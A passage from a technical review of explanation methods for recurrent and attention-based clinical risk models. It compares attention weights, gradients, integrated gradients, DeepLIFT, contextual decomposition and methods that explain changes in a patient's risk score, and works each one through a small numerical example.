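Jain and Wallace also tested whether different attention weights would have changed the prediction. They shuffled a trained model's attention weights, and in many cases the output hardly changed. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the output by no more than 0.01. For one negative movie review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative highlighted "was", with the same prediction. But shuffling changed the prediction considerably for patients with diabetes, probably because a few words in their summaries reveal the diagnosis.

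Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to the substituted weights. A trained model computes its weights with parameters that it learned together with everything else, so weights inserted by hand, separately for each text, do not show that any working model would produce them. They also argued that the existence of a second explanation does not make the first one false. They proposed four tests of their own, all on single-layer bidirectional LSTMs:

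- They forced all attention weights to be equal. On two news tasks this hardly affected accuracy, so those tasks could not show much about attention. On diabetes, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with 1 the best) fell from 0.775 to 0.706.
- They retrained the model from eight random starting points. For summaries without diabetes, the weights varied considerably between runs, which makes the differences found by Jain and Wallace less remarkable.
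- They gave the LSTM's weights to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. On diabetes it scored 0.753 with them, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights.
- They trained a complete second model to imitate the first one's predictions while attending to different words. It succeeded on all four remaining tasks, with no loss of accuracy worth mentioning. However, its weights were mostly poor guides for the simple network, which scored only 0.503 with them on diabetes. Anemia was an exception, as the two sets of weights worked equally well.

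The last two results partly support both sides. Trained attention weights carry information about which words matter for the task. But two models can make nearly the same predictions with quite different weights, so the weights cannot be the only correct explanation of a prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter advise caution to anyone looking for a single faithful explanation, but think attention may still provide plausible ones.

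Even apart from mixing, attention weights can misrank the hidden states. According to the summary of the debate in *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Serrano and Smith altered attention weights and found that the largest often did not identify the hidden states most important to the output. This would be expected if $w^\top h_j$ varies a lot between states. In *Staying True to Your Word*, Tutek and Šnajder (2020) tried to fix attention by adding a word-level training objective. They report that this makes faithful explanations from recurrent networks more credible.

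All these experiments used complete texts, whereas a hospital monitor receives numbers over days. None of them tested explanations for a change in the risk score, which a doctor may want.

### Attention in recent clinical models

Tests on clinical measurements have since shown that results depend heavily on the model. Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, compared raw attention with other methods on intensive-care records, though none of their models was a classic recurrent network. They replaced each method's top-ranked measurements with the patient's nearest other value of the same variable and recorded how far the prediction moved. In a transformer, the average movement was 0.053 for attention, 0.060 for integrated gradients (the method of Sundararajan and colleagues) and 0.002 for random rankings. When they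 pretrained the same transformer, the averages were 0.019, 0.051 and 0.003. Attention was therefore informative in both cases, but pretraining removed most of its advantage over random rankings.

Combining attention with gradients seems to work better. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a method that multiplies attention weights by gradients of the prediction. The gradients add information that attention weights lack about how the model uses the states it attends to. The method was more faithful than integrated gradients in four of six combinations of model and task, and about 15 times faster. The study did not test raw attention weights, so its results do not support interpreting them directly.

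Three of the six combinations used StageNet, a recurrent network, with an added attention layer. Fan and colleagues conclude that the layer does not harm accuracy, and most of their results are consistent with this. For deaths, one measure of accuracy rose slightly and another (AUC) fell from 0.958 to 0.944. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a rare complication, the F1 score fell from 0.168 to 0.057, though F1 scores are unstable when there are few cases.

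How often staff measure a variable can also distort its attention weight. *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning* compares attention with SHAP, a method for estimating Shapley values. Both methods emphasized heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen saturation and lactate. They disagreed on glucose and white blood cells, among other variables, and attention sometimes gave more weight to frequently recorded vital signs than to laboratory results that had more effect on the score.

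*CVTA* (Joshi and Hauskrecht, October 2026) forecasts measurements from each variable's latest value, its recent slope and the time since it was last measured. It uses no hidden states, so its attention weights refer to actual measurements. For a patient whose lactate rose from 16.96 to 22.42, the model predicted 21.33 and gave its largest weights to bicarbonate (0.22), lactate itself (0.17) and breathing rate (0.11). The researchers explain each of these by its medical link to lactate, for example that bicarbonate buffers the acid.

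However, their equations compute these weights from the identity of the variables, whether staff have measured them and how long ago. The measured values enter only afterward, so if the patient's bicarbonate had been normal but measured at the same times, its weight would still have been 0.22. The weights can show which variables the model generally uses to forecast lactate, but not that an abnormal bicarbonate value drove this forecast.

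### Recurrent networks that keep features apart

If mixing makes hidden states hard to read, another solution is to prevent it. Rahman, Chang and Rubin (2021), in *Interpretable Additive Recurrent Neural Networks For Multivariate Clinical Time Series*, gave each feature a hidden state of its own, a single number that only this feature's measurements can update. They did this with a GRU, a relative of the LSTM with fewer gates, by setting to zero every connection between different features. Between measurements, the state $h_t^d$ of feature $d$ decays toward a resting level $\mu_t^d$ at a rate $\gamma_t^d$ that depends on the measurement's age, and the model adds the results up in log odds:

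$$\hat{h}_t^d = \mu_t^d + (h_t^d - \mu_t^d)\,e^{-\gamma_t^d}, \qquad \ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = b + \sum_d w_d\, \hat{h}_t^d.$$

Each term $w_d \hat{h}_t^d$ is the signed contribution of one feature. The differences between the terms at $t_1$ and $t_0$ sum exactly to the change in log odds, so they also explain a change in score, which raw attention cannot do. The features' contributions are completely separate only if each feature's resting level and decay rate also do not depend on the other features, an option Rahman and colleagues describe.

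Rahman and colleagues report that their additive network was about as accurate as unrestricted recurrent networks. For predicting whether patients would need treatment for unstable blood pressure, its AUC was 0.862, compared with 0.858 to 0.862 for the best unrestricted networks and 0.797 for logistic regression. For predicting deaths in hospital, its AUC was 0.846, compared with 0.855 for the best unrestricted network, a difference within the variation between training runs. They conclude that accuracy and interpretability need not conflict. However, they limited the competing networks to one hidden unit per feature to keep the models similar in size, and larger networks might have done better. In *FocusLearn*, Su (2023) warns that additive neural networks can fall far behind deep networks on time series, and proposes a recurrent network with attention that selects and weights features before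 separate modules process them. This model matched the deep networks in Su's experiments.

An additive network also attributes risk to a feature such as heart rate, but not to a single reading such as the one at three o'clock, because the hidden state for heart rate mixes all earlier heart rates. If the toy inputs were three readings of one test, the network would attribute the whole score to that test. If they came from three different tests, the network would have no terms for the products between them, which make up more than half of the toy score. Because contributions decay, a feature can account for part of a score change even when nobody has measured it since $t_0$.

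## Gradients of the current score

RETAIN and the additive networks explain themselves because their designers restricted how they combine inputs. Gradients need no such restriction and no retraining, so they also work on an ordinary LSTM. The gradient of the risk score with respect to an earlier input is the rate at which the score would change if that input had been slightly different. It is the simplest of the weights that Hardt and colleagues test:

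$$a_t = \frac{\partial p_{t_1}}{\partial x_t}, \qquad t \le t_1.$$

If an input has several features, each gets its own number.

### Following the score back through the hidden states

An earlier input can reach the score only through the hidden states that follow it, so the chain rule turns its gradient into a product:

$$\frac{\partial p_{t_1}}{\partial x_t} = \frac{\partial p_{t_1}}{\partial h_{t_1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_{t_1}}{\partial h_{t_1-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial h_{t+1}}{\partial h_t} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_t}.$$

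Backpropagation through time computes this product from the left. It starts with the derivative of the score with respect to the newest hidden state and multiplies by one more factor for each step back. At every step, multiplying the running product by the last factor gives the gradient for that step's input. One backward pass yields the weights of all inputs, whereas a method that removes inputs one by one has to rerun the network for each. The pass needs all the intermediate states, so a system that stores only the latest one, like the payment-card system of Branco and colleagues, would first have to replay the record.

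Hardt and colleagues work out the product for a linear system with matrices $A$ and $B$, where $h_t = Ah_{t-1} + Bx_t$ and $p_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h_t \rVert^2$. The derivative of the score with respect to $h_{t_1}$ is $h_{t_1}^\top$, each step back adds a factor $A$, and the input enters through $B$:

$$a_t = h_{t_1}^\top A^{t_1-t} B.$$

In the running example, $A = 0.8$, $B = 1$ and the hidden state at step 3 is 3.44. The gradients are therefore 3.44 × 0.64 = 2.20 for the first input, 3.44 × 0.8 = 2.75 for the second and 3.44 for the third.

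An input's size affects these gradients only through $h_{t_1}$, which all the inputs share. If the inputs were 3, 1 and 1, the gradients would be 2.38, 2.98 and 3.72. The first input would still rank last, although it would supply more than half of the hidden state.

### Vanishing and exploding gradients

The time step appears in the formula only as the power of $A$, so gradients shrink or grow exponentially with the age of the input. With a factor of 0.8 per step, an input from 20 steps ago has a gradient about 0.01 times that of the newest input, because $0.8^{20} \approx 0.01$. With a factor of 1.1, its gradient is 6.7 times as large as the newest input's. If the hidden state is a single number, ranking inputs by gradient therefore sorts them by age, newest first with a factor of 0.8 and oldest first with 1.1. With a larger hidden state, the ranking need not follow age, because $A$ can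 preserve some directions and erase others, and a test that feeds into a preserved direction keeps its gradient as it ages.

In the linear system, a vanishing gradient correctly reflects that the model has kept only 1% of the old input, and a faithful ranking should reflect that too. Hardt and colleagues suggest two ways to limit vanishing gradients: using an LSTM and applying time restriction. With time restriction, if the doctor last looked five events ago, the powers of 0.8 for the remaining inputs range only from 0.41 to 1.

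LSTMs help less than one might hope. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied saliency, the absolute value of the gradient. They argue that once the terms containing weight matrices have died out, each step back multiplies the gradient by roughly

$$o_t \odot (1-\tanh^2(c_t)) \odot f_t.$$

This overstates the decay, because along the direct path through the cell state the first two factors apply only once, at the end. But the forget gate $f_t$ applies at every step, and a gate of 0.9 leaves 12% of the gradient after 20 steps.

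To check whether gradients miss inputs that a network uses, Ismail and colleagues built sequences of random noise with 100 steps and 100 features. They added 1 to a block of values in one class and subtracted 1 in the other, so only that block could reveal the class. They then measured the overlap between the data and the saliency map on a scale from 0 to 1. (Even a perfect map would fall well short of 1, because the noise outside the block counts against it.)

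| Steps with the signal | LSTM: accuracy | LSTM: overlap | Modified LSTM: accuracy | Modified LSTM: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 | 53.4% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.103 |
| 30 to 70 | 98.6% | 0.000 | 100% | 0.124 |
| 70 to 100 | 100% | 0.019 | 100% | 0.110 |

The first row is weak evidence against gradients because the ordinary LSTM performed close to chance and had hardly learned the signal. The second row is stronger evidence because the network could reach 98.6% only by using the middle steps, yet the overlap was still zero.

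Saturation is one possible reason. If an entry of the cell state is 3, its tanh is 0.995 and the slope there is 0.01, so the entry can strongly affect the output while its gradient is tiny. Old inputs have to act through this saturated tanh, but the newest input can also act through the output gate, which bypasses it.

Ismail and colleagues found a similar result with brain scans. They trained networks to recognize which task a person had performed, using recordings in which a rest period followed the task. Networks trained on the rest period alone did no better than chance. Yet more than 70% of the inputs in the LSTM's top tenth by saliency came from the rest period, and removing that top tenth lowered its accuracy by only 2%. Removing the inputs that the modified network's gradients ranked highest lowered the same ordinary LSTM's accuracy by 6%, so the LSTM had been relying on earlier inputs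 that its own gradients ranked too low.

The modification is called input-cell attention. At each step, the LSTM receives learned weighted averages of all inputs so far instead of only the newest input. This gives the gradient a short path from the final step to every input. The modification has to be present at every step, because when the researchers added it only to the last 10, saliency lasted longer but still vanished. A hospital already using an LSTM would have to train a new network, and the explanations would then describe that network rather than the original.

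### From slopes to shares of the score

A gradient measures how a small change in an input would affect the score, but a doctor usually wants to know how much the input contributed. Multiplying each gradient by its input gets closer to that with little extra computation. In a linear model, the product is exactly the coefficient times the value. In the running example, the products are 2.20, 2.75 and 6.88, which sum to 11.83, twice the score of 5.92. The sum is double the score because the score is quadratic. Its slope at the end of the curve is twice the average slope on the way there, and the multiplication applies that final slope to the whole curve.

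The opposite error occurs where the score levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, and so is its product with the input, although the input accounts for the entire output.

Their solution, integrated gradients, is to average the slope over the whole way. One chooses a reference sequence $b$, moves in a straight line from $b$ to the real inputs $x$, and computes the gradient at every point:

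$$a_t = (x_t - b_t)\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial p_{t_1}}{\partial x_t}\right|_{b+\alpha(x-b)} d\alpha.$$

These weights satisfy completeness. As $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1, the score changes at a rate equal to the sum of the terms $(x_t - b_t)\,\partial p_{t_1}/\partial x_t$, and integrating this rate gives the difference $p_{t_1}(x) - p_{t_1}(b)$.

Hardt and colleagues show that, in the linear system, the average gradient is the mean of the gradients at the two ends of the line. With a reference of zeros, the gradient at the start is zero, so each average is half the gradient at the end.

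| Input | Value | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| Second | 1 | 2.75 | 2.75 | 1.38 |
| Third | 2 | 3.44 | 6.88 | 3.44 |
| Sum | | 8.39 | 11.83 | 5.92 |

Integrated gradients, shown in the last column, also split each product in the toy score equally between its two inputs. The third input therefore gets 2 from its own square and half of the 2.88 that it shares with the other inputs. Gradient times input counts the full 2.88 twice, once for the third input and once for the others, and it also doubles the squares.

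The split is equal because the path is a straight line. If the path instead raised the first input to its real value, then the second, then the third, the weights would still sum to 5.92, but the third input would get 4.88, because the products involving it would appear only once it was raised. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only path that always gives equal weights to interchangeable inputs with equal values. That argument is less compelling for a record with a natural order than for an image.

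A computer approximates the integral by adding up gradients at evenly spaced points, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the error within 5%. With their formula and 20 points, the toy weights sum to 6.21 instead of 5.92, which is 5% too high. Comparing the sum with the score difference is therefore a useful test of whether there are enough points. A translation system built from LSTMs needed 100 to 1,000 points. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, 2018) reports that, for an LSTM that classified restaurant and shop reviews, numerical problems made the results unusable for about 6% of the reviews.

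### What a reference of zeros stands for

Integrated gradients explain the difference between the current score and the score at a reference input, which the analyst has to choose. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the score at the reference is close to zero and that the reference contains no signal. A black image passes both checks, but a suitable reference patient is harder to find. *Explaining Latent Representations with a Corpus of Examples* (2021) points out that a patient whose features contain no information makes little sense, and uses the average patient instead.

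In a hospital model with normalized laboratory results, a value of zero is an average result. In the input format of Hardt and colleagues, it can also mean that nobody ran the test. An all-zero reference sets the presence indicators to zero as well, so it represents a record in which staff measured nothing, and the attributions include the effect of deciding to order a test. A reference that sets only the values to zero and keeps the indicators represents a patient who had the same tests at the same times, all with average results, so the attributions leave out the effect of that decision.

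The straight line from the first reference also passes through impossible records. Halfway along, each indicator is 0.5, although a test is either run or not. The training data contained no such inputs, so the network's gradients there may have little to do with how it scores real patients.

The factor $x_t - b_t$ causes a more basic problem. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes, for pixels, that a value equal to the reference gets a weight of zero however much the model depends on it. A tidal volume of 500 ml is common among ventilated patients, so its normalized value may be close to zero. Integrated gradients would then give it almost no weight, even if it raised the predicted risk. A blood pressure that had fallen from high to average would also get almost no weight.

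Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, found this problem in recordings of pressure in the esophagus. Low pressure can itself be the abnormality, so a reference of zeros matches the abnormal region and reduces its weight. They recommend using a generative model to produce a reference that shows the same patient without the disease. On three sets of medical images, this gave more faithful attributions than references of zeros, blurred images or noise. Applying the method to laboratory records would require a model that can generate a believable healthy version of a patient's whole history.

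No single alternative reference works everywhere. *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) compared common references on tabular data and found that none was best overall, though some rarely separated important features from unimportant ones. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions and that researchers should report the reference along with the weights. For a patient under observation, the patient's own earlier results are an obvious choice, and the attribution then explains the change in risk instead of its level.

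### Two other ways to divide the score

DeepLIFT also compares the inputs with a reference, but replaces the average over many gradients with a single backward pass. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, run the network once on the reference and once on the real inputs. For each unit with one input, they divide the difference in its output by the difference in its input, then multiply these ratios backward through the network in place of derivatives. In the running example, the score differs by 5.92 and the hidden state by 3.44, so the ratio is 1.72. Multiplying this ratio by the powers of 0.8 and the inputs gives attributions of 1.10, 1.38 and 3.44, the same as those from integrated gradients.

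DeepLIFT and integrated gradients do not always agree. DeepLIFT's weights satisfy completeness, but they can depend on how a network computes its output. Sundararajan and colleagues construct two small networks that return the same output for every input. For inputs of 3 and 1 with a reference of zeros, the basic DeepLIFT rule gives weights of 1.5 and −0.5 on one network and 2 and −1 on the other. Integrated gradients gives the same weights on both because it uses only the gradients of the overall function. DeepLIFT's basic rules also do not cover the gates in an LSTM, which multiply two changing quantities, because the rules apply only to weighted sums and functions of one input.

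Contextual decomposition starts with those products. Murdoch and colleagues choose one or more inputs and split each hidden state into two parts:

$$h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t.$$

Here $\beta_t$ comes from the chosen inputs alone, and $\gamma_t$ contains everything else, including interactions between chosen and other inputs. To carry the split through a gate, the method first writes the gate's value as a sum of contributions, averaging over the orders in which the terms could enter. It then multiplies out the products and sorts the resulting terms into the two parts. After the last time step, the output layer's weights turn $\beta_T$ into a score for the chosen inputs.

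This requires the output layer to be linear in the hidden state, and the toy score is not. Applying the same sorting rule to its square would give the three inputs 0.20, 0.32 and 2.00, leaving out all the products between inputs. Scoring the second and third inputs as a pair gives 3.92, which is 1.60 more than the sum of their separate scores. The difference is their interaction, which gradients and integrated gradients do not provide.

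Scoring groups of inputs is useful when context reverses the meaning of an input. Murdoch and colleagues found that other methods, including integrated gradients, rated "favorite" as neutral or negative in the phrase "used to be my favorite". Contextual decomposition rated "my favorite" strongly positive and "used to be" strongly negative. However, *LSTMs Compose (and Learn) Bottom-Up* (2020) stresses that the decomposition is approximate, and that one source of error is how it separates the chosen inputs from their interactions.

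*Interpreting patient-Specific risk prediction using contextual decomposition of BiLSTMs* (AlSaad, Malluhi and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to doctor's visits of 11,071 young children with breathing problems, to explain predictions of asthma at school age. For one child with 14 visits, no single visit stood out, but the first four, which included an asthma diagnosis before the age of one, had the highest score as a group. For about 90% of the children tested, the method's top-ranked visit was among the top three in a ranking based on logistic regression. This supports the method only modestly. The regression ignores the order of visits and predicted asthma much less accurately than the LSTM (an AUC of 0.702 against 0.831), so close agreement could also mean that the explanation misses what the LSTM learned beyond what the regression captures.

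### Masking part of the record

Integrated gradients with a zero baseline scale every value in the record by the same factor at each point on the path. In *TIMING*, Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) object that, for time series, the gradients therefore never show how the model responds when one part of a pattern is present and another is missing. They also object that a uniformly scaled record may be unlike anything in the training data.

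Their method therefore shrinks only part of the record at a time. A random mask $M$ has a 1 for each value that will grow from zero to its real size and a 0 for each value that stays at its real size throughout. For a value with a 1 in the mask, the weight is

$$a_{t,d}(M) = x_{t,d}\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial p_{t_1}}{\partial x_{t,d}}\right|_{\alpha M \odot x + (1-M)\odot x} d\alpha,$$

where $d$ numbers the features. The final weight is the average over many such masks. TIMING draws whole segments of consecutive steps, by default 50 segments of 10 to 48 steps, because independent random points would break up the patterns that carry meaning in a time series. Computing a full integral for every mask would be slow, so Jang and colleagues draw a new mask at each point of a single path. An explanation then takes about 0.04 seconds per record. (Despite its full name, Temporality-Aware Integrated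 Gradients, the method is unrelated to the temporal integrated gradients of Hardt and colleagues, which use a carried-forward reference.)

This method does not preserve completeness. In the running example, suppose the mask is random and each of the other inputs has an even chance of staying at its real size. The average weights are then 1.55, 1.90 and 4.16, which sum to 7.61 instead of 5.92. When both inputs of a product grow together, each gets half of it, but when one stays fixed, the other gets all of it. Each input therefore gets three quarters on average, so the method counts every product one and a half times. Jang and colleagues accept this because the method lets them see each value in more than one context.

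How much the masking helps depends on the data. In a test on a recurrent network that predicted death from intensive-care records, the 50 top-ranked values were removed one at a time and the changes in the prediction were added up. The total was 0.342 for ordinary integrated gradients, 0.350 to 0.354 with random points and 0.366 with segments. The standard errors were about 0.02, so the improvement on hospital data was small relative to the uncertainty. In a similar test on sensor data from boilers, the total more than doubled, from 0.752 to 1.578.

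DeepLIFT reached only 0.142 on the intensive-care records, so ordinary integrated gradients were already a strong choice there. Masking also doesn't fix the main weakness of the zero reference. The formula still multiplies by $x_{t,d}$, so a normalized result that is exactly average gets no weight under any mask.

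## Gradient methods that explain a change in the score

The gradient methods of the previous section explain how high the current score is. Time restriction does not make their weights explain the change in the score. In the running example with $t_0 = 2$, integrated gradients has a weight of 3.44 after time restriction, while the score rose by 4.30. Other methods are designed to explain the change, and they differ mainly in what they compare the new data with.

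### Crediting each event with its own step

The simplest rule credits every event with the change in the score when it arrived:

$$a_t = p_t - p_{t-1}.$$

Hardt and colleagues present this as a discrete version of the score's derivative with respect to time. It requires only the scores the model has already produced. The weights after $t_0$ add up exactly to the score change because the intermediate scores cancel. Later events don't change an event's weight. In the running example the weights are 0.5, 1.12 and 4.2968, so with $t_0 = 2$ the third input gets the whole change.

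The rule cannot divide a change in the score among several results in the same step, so Hardt and colleagues trained an LSTM that reads one result at a time. But one blood sample can produce a dozen results, and their order in the record may be arbitrary. If the second and third inputs of the running example swapped places, the input of 2 would get 3.42 instead of 4.30.

The rule also credits an event with any change in the score that would have happened without it. If the third input had been 0, the hidden state would have decayed to 1.44 and the score would have fallen from 1.62 to 1.04. The third input's credit of 4.30 is therefore the sum of its own effect, 4.88, and a change of −0.58 from decay that it did not cause. In a hospital model, the risk might rise because six hours have passed since the last event, and the rule would credit that rise to the next potassium result.

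Noise is the main weakness. If the score goes from 0.30 to 0.38 after a sodium result, back to 0.31 after a glucose result, and up to 0.41 after a lactate result, the weights are 0.08, −0.07 and 0.10. Sodium ranks just behind lactate, although the next result canceled nearly all of its effect. If every score contains an independent random error, each weight contains two of them, and so does the total change. The total may be large compared with that error, but the individual weights usually are not. A rise of 0.2 spread over 40 new events averages 0.005 per event. If the error in each score has a standard deviation of 0.01, the error in each weight has a standard deviation of 0.014, and the top of the ranking will consist largely of events whose errors happened to be large and positive.

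To reduce the noise, Hardt and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that the model minimizes in training:

$$\eta \sum_t (p_t - p_{t-1})^2, \qquad \eta = 0.005.$$

For the patient they show, this removes much of the noise and preserves the shape of the risk curve, but it also lowers the predicted risk overall. They suggest the lower risk may not affect the explanations, which depend only on differences between scores.

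However, the penalty acts on those same differences, so it reduces real jumps along with noise. Because it squares them, a jump of 0.4 in one step adds 0.0008 to the loss, while the same rise spread evenly over four steps adds 0.0002. Training therefore favors a model that reacts gradually, and some of the credit for an alarming result can go to the results that follow it. The smoothed network is also a different model from the one without the penalty, so a hospital that also used it to generate alerts would have to choose a new alarm threshold.

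### Comparing new results with the patient's old ones

Hardt and colleagues' second proposed method, temporal integrated gradients, compares the real record with a reference sequence in which no result changes after $t_0$. The two are identical up to $t_0$. After that, the reference contains the same measurements at the same times, but forward-filling replaces each actual value with that test's last value up to $t_0$.

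Their example is a patient whose doctor last looked at 1:30 pm:

| Time | Measured temperature (°F) | Reference | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | 99.0 | 99.0 | 0 |
| 1 pm | 100.1 | 100.1 | 0 |
| 2 pm | 100.2 | 100.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 pm | 100.9 | 100.1 | 0.8 |

The rest of the calculation is ordinary integrated gradients, with the last column as the difference from the reference.

The method averages gradients along a path because the predicted risk may respond unevenly to changes in an input. At 102°F, another tenth of a degree may hardly affect the predicted risk, so the plain gradient is small. If the patient's temperature was 98°F at the last visit, the path from 98 to 102 crosses the fever threshold of 100.4, and the average gradient includes any steep rise in risk there.

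This reference also has two advantages over a reference of zeros. First, a normal-looking value can get a large weight if it differs from the patient's earlier values. For the sepsis patient whose oxygen saturation made the odds ratio misleading, the method selected a diastolic blood pressure of 55 and a mean pressure of 74, along with low urine output. Neither pressure was low enough to require emergency treatment on its own, but they had earlier been 72 and 95. Second, the presence indicators and time gaps get no weight because they are the same in both sequences.

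Inputs up to $t_0$ also get zero weight, so only later inputs can receive credit for the change. Because the path never changes the earlier inputs, the hidden state at $t_0$ is the same at every point along the path, and a system that has stored this state needs to replay only the events after $t_0$. Tests that staff first run after $t_0$ need separate treatment because they have no old value to carry forward. An analyst has to choose a substitute, such as an average result, and that choice affects the test's weight.

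In the running example with $t_0 = 2$, the reference is 1, 1, 1. It leads to a hidden state of 1.44 + 1 = 2.44 and a score of 2.9768. Only the third input differs from its reference value, by 1, and the average gradient is (2.44 + 3.44)/2, so its weight is 2.94. The score, however, rose by 4.2968. The remainder is 1.3568, and the following identity shows where it comes from:

$$p_{t_1}(x) - p_{t_0}(x) = \underbrace{p_{t_1}(x) - p_{t_1}(b)}_{2.94} + \underbrace{p_{t_1}(b) - p_{t_0}(x)}_{1.3568}.$$

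The weights add up to the first difference, which is how much higher the score is than it would have been with unchanged results. The second difference is the rise that would have occurred if the third result had repeated the second result. Temporal integrated gradients are therefore complete for the first difference rather than for the change in score.

The two quantities can have opposite signs. If the third input were 0.5 instead of 2, the score would still rise, from 1.62 to 1.88. But a repeated value of 1 would have raised it to 2.98, so the only new input would get a weight of −1.10. If the third input were 1, its weight would be zero, and the rise of 1.36 would be unexplained. The same could happen in a hospital if a patient's heart rate stays at 130 and staff start checking it every ten minutes. A network that has learned to associate frequent checks with danger would raise the risk,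 and every weight would be zero. A doctor looking for new findings may not need to know that the score rose because worried colleagues were checking the patient more often, but someone auditing the alert would.

The published analysis of the linear system contains a slip that matters to anyone who implements the method from it. The general definition multiplies the average gradient by the difference between input and reference, but the formula that Hardt and colleagues derive for the linear system leaves this factor out:

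$$S_t(b, x) = \left(\frac{h_{t_1}[b] + h_{t_1}[x]}{2}\right)^{\!\top} A^{t_1 - t} B.$$

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) treats the difference and the gradients as separate components of the method, and the linear formula gives only the gradients. Leaving out the difference doesn't affect the result for the third input, because its difference is 1. But the formula also gives 1.88 and 2.35 to the first two inputs, which have not changed and should get zero.

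A Python library for explaining time-series models includes a routine called Temporal Integrated Gradients, which can be confused with the method of Hardt and colleagues but computes something different. According to *Source code for tint.attr.temporal_ig*, the routine cuts off the series at each step in turn and moves only the last remaining input from its reference to its real value. With the default reference of zeros, the running example gets weights of 0.5, 1.30 and 4.88. Each weight describes an input's effect on the score at the moment it arrived, not on $p_3$, so these weights are closer to the step-by-step differences, but without the decay. The method of Hardt and colleagues gives 2.94 where this routine gives 4.88.

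### Treating the change as the output to explain

A more general solution leaves the attribution method alone and changes the function it explains. In Delta-XAI, which Kim and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, a wrapper function subtracts one output of the model from the other. If $X_s$ is the window of the last $W$ inputs at step $s$, and $f$ is the model, then

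$$g = f(X_{t_1}) - f(X_{t_0}).$$

The input to $g$ runs from the start of the older window to the end of the newer one. An attribution method can treat $g$ like any other model, without retraining. If it removes a blood pressure reading that lies in both windows, for example, both outputs change, and the reading is credited with its net effect on the difference. The windows must overlap, so with 48-hour windows, $t_0$ must be less than 48 hours before $t_1$.

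Kim and colleagues explain the class whose probability has risen most, unless the user chooses another. In a two-class model, when a patient's risk falls, they therefore explain the rise in the probability of staying well. A positive weight then marks a reassuring result, and a display that doesn't explain this would be easy to misread.

Explaining the two scores separately and subtracting the weights fails for many methods. Kim and colleagues tried it with Dynamask, which learns a mask over the inputs. They then removed the 50 highest-ranked values one at a time and added up the resulting changes in $g$. This total is the measure that Jang and colleagues introduced with TIMING. It was 0.00014 with subtraction and 0.01172 with the wrapper, so the values that subtraction ranked highest hardly affected the change.

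Subtraction does work for methods whose weights are linear in the model, meaning that the weights for a difference of two functions are the difference of their weights. Integrated gradients have this property if both calculations use the same reference. A monitoring system can then compute the weights for each score once and reuse them for every pair of times. (The same condition led Kim and colleagues to adapt GradSHAP, which averages gradients over several references. They run it separately for the two scores with a shared reference and subtract.)

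If such a method also satisfies completeness, the score change splits into three sums. Write $a_t(s)$ for the weight of input $t$ in the explanation of the score at step $s$, added up over its features:

$$f(X_{t_1}) - f(X_{t_0}) = \underbrace{\sum_{t=t_0+1}^{t_1} a_t(t_1)}_{\text{new inputs}} + \underbrace{\sum_{t=t_1-W+1}^{t_0} \big[a_t(t_1) - a_t(t_0)\big]}_{\text{delayed effects}} - \underbrace{\sum_{t=t_0-W+1}^{t_1-W} a_t(t_0)}_{\text{dropped inputs}}.$$

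By completeness, the weights at $t_1$ sum to $f(X_{t_1})$ minus the reference score, and the weights at $t_0$ sum to $f(X_{t_0})$ minus the same score. Subtracting the second sum from the first cancels the reference score, and sorting the weights by time gives the formula.

The model in the running example carries its state forward and drops nothing, so only the first two sums apply. With a reference of zeros, integrated gradients attribute 0.72 and 0.90 to the first two inputs at step 2, and 1.1008 and 1.376 at step 3.

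| Input | Weight at step 3 | Weight at step 2 | Contribution to the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.1008 | 0.72 | 0.3808 |
| Second | 1.376 | 0.90 | 0.476 |
| Third | 3.44 | (not yet received) | 3.44 |
| Sum | 5.9168 | 1.62 | 4.2968 |

The contributions add up to the score change. About a fifth of the rise, 0.8568, is attributed to inputs that the model had already received, and time restriction discards this share.

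A positive delayed effect can come entirely from an old result's interaction with a new one, so it is not necessarily a late response to the old result alone. In the example, the first input's own square and its product with the second input shrink by 0.26 in total as the hidden state decays, but the first input also gets half of its product with the new third input, which adds 0.64. Had the third input been 0, both delayed effects would have been negative, at −0.26 and −0.32. A doctor who saw only the old result highlighted would not know which new result was responsible.

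The third sum appears when the model uses windows. Suppose the model in the example processes only the last two inputs. At step 2 it reads 1 and 1 and gives the same score as before, 1.62. At step 3 it reads 1 and 2, which gives a hidden state of 2.8 and a score of 3.92. The change of 2.30 consists of 2.80 from the new input, a delayed effect of 0.22 from the second input, and −0.72 because the first input has left the window. A doctor would probably want to know when a fall in the score comes only from this third sum.

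For the version that carries its state, the methods divide the change as follows:

| Method, with $t_0 = 2$ | First input | Second input | Third input | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step difference | 0 | 0 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| Time-restricted integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | 3.44 | 3.44 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0 | 0 | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Integrated gradients with the wrapper | 0.38 | 0.48 | 3.44 | 4.30 |

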